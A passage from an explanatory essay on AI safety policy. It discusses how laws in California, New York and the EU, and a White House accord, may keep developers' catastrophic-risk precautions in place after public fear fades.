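Some of these precautions are no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for AI now call on leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The European code details duties under the EU's AI Act. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain roughly the information that California and the EU expect, so even if Anthropic stopped publishing them, it would probably still have to do much of the analysis behind them.

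Under the White House accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise to the government, which is riskier than quietly revising its own policy, but the accord is voluntary.

Developers can still drop the most expensive precautions on their own. These include delays to training, the 14-day wait, and much of the monitoring that uses so much of OpenAI's computing. If fear fades, these precautions are the most likely to go, while the published frameworks stay in place. METR's count of companies with frameworks could therefore remain at twelve. A better measure would compare what a developer does with what the law requires of it. Anthropic makes this comparison somewhat easier by describing its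 legal duties and its voluntary policy in separate documents.

Legal duties can keep a precaution in use after people no longer fear the accident it guards against. After Hurricane Sandy, for example, the aid rules kept flood victims in New York insured for three years. But California's law still lets a developer weaken its safety framework.

Laws can also keep a precaution in place after developers lose interest in it, if legislators require it while developers are still taking it. The frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily from 2023 became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. The vaccination equations don't include such laws, although school vaccine requirements have the same effect in practice.

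Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring outside testing and embedded evaluators and by limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has already paid for first steps of this kind, so a law that made its rivals do the same would remove much of its competitive disadvantage. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support such a law even if it had become less afraid of accidents.
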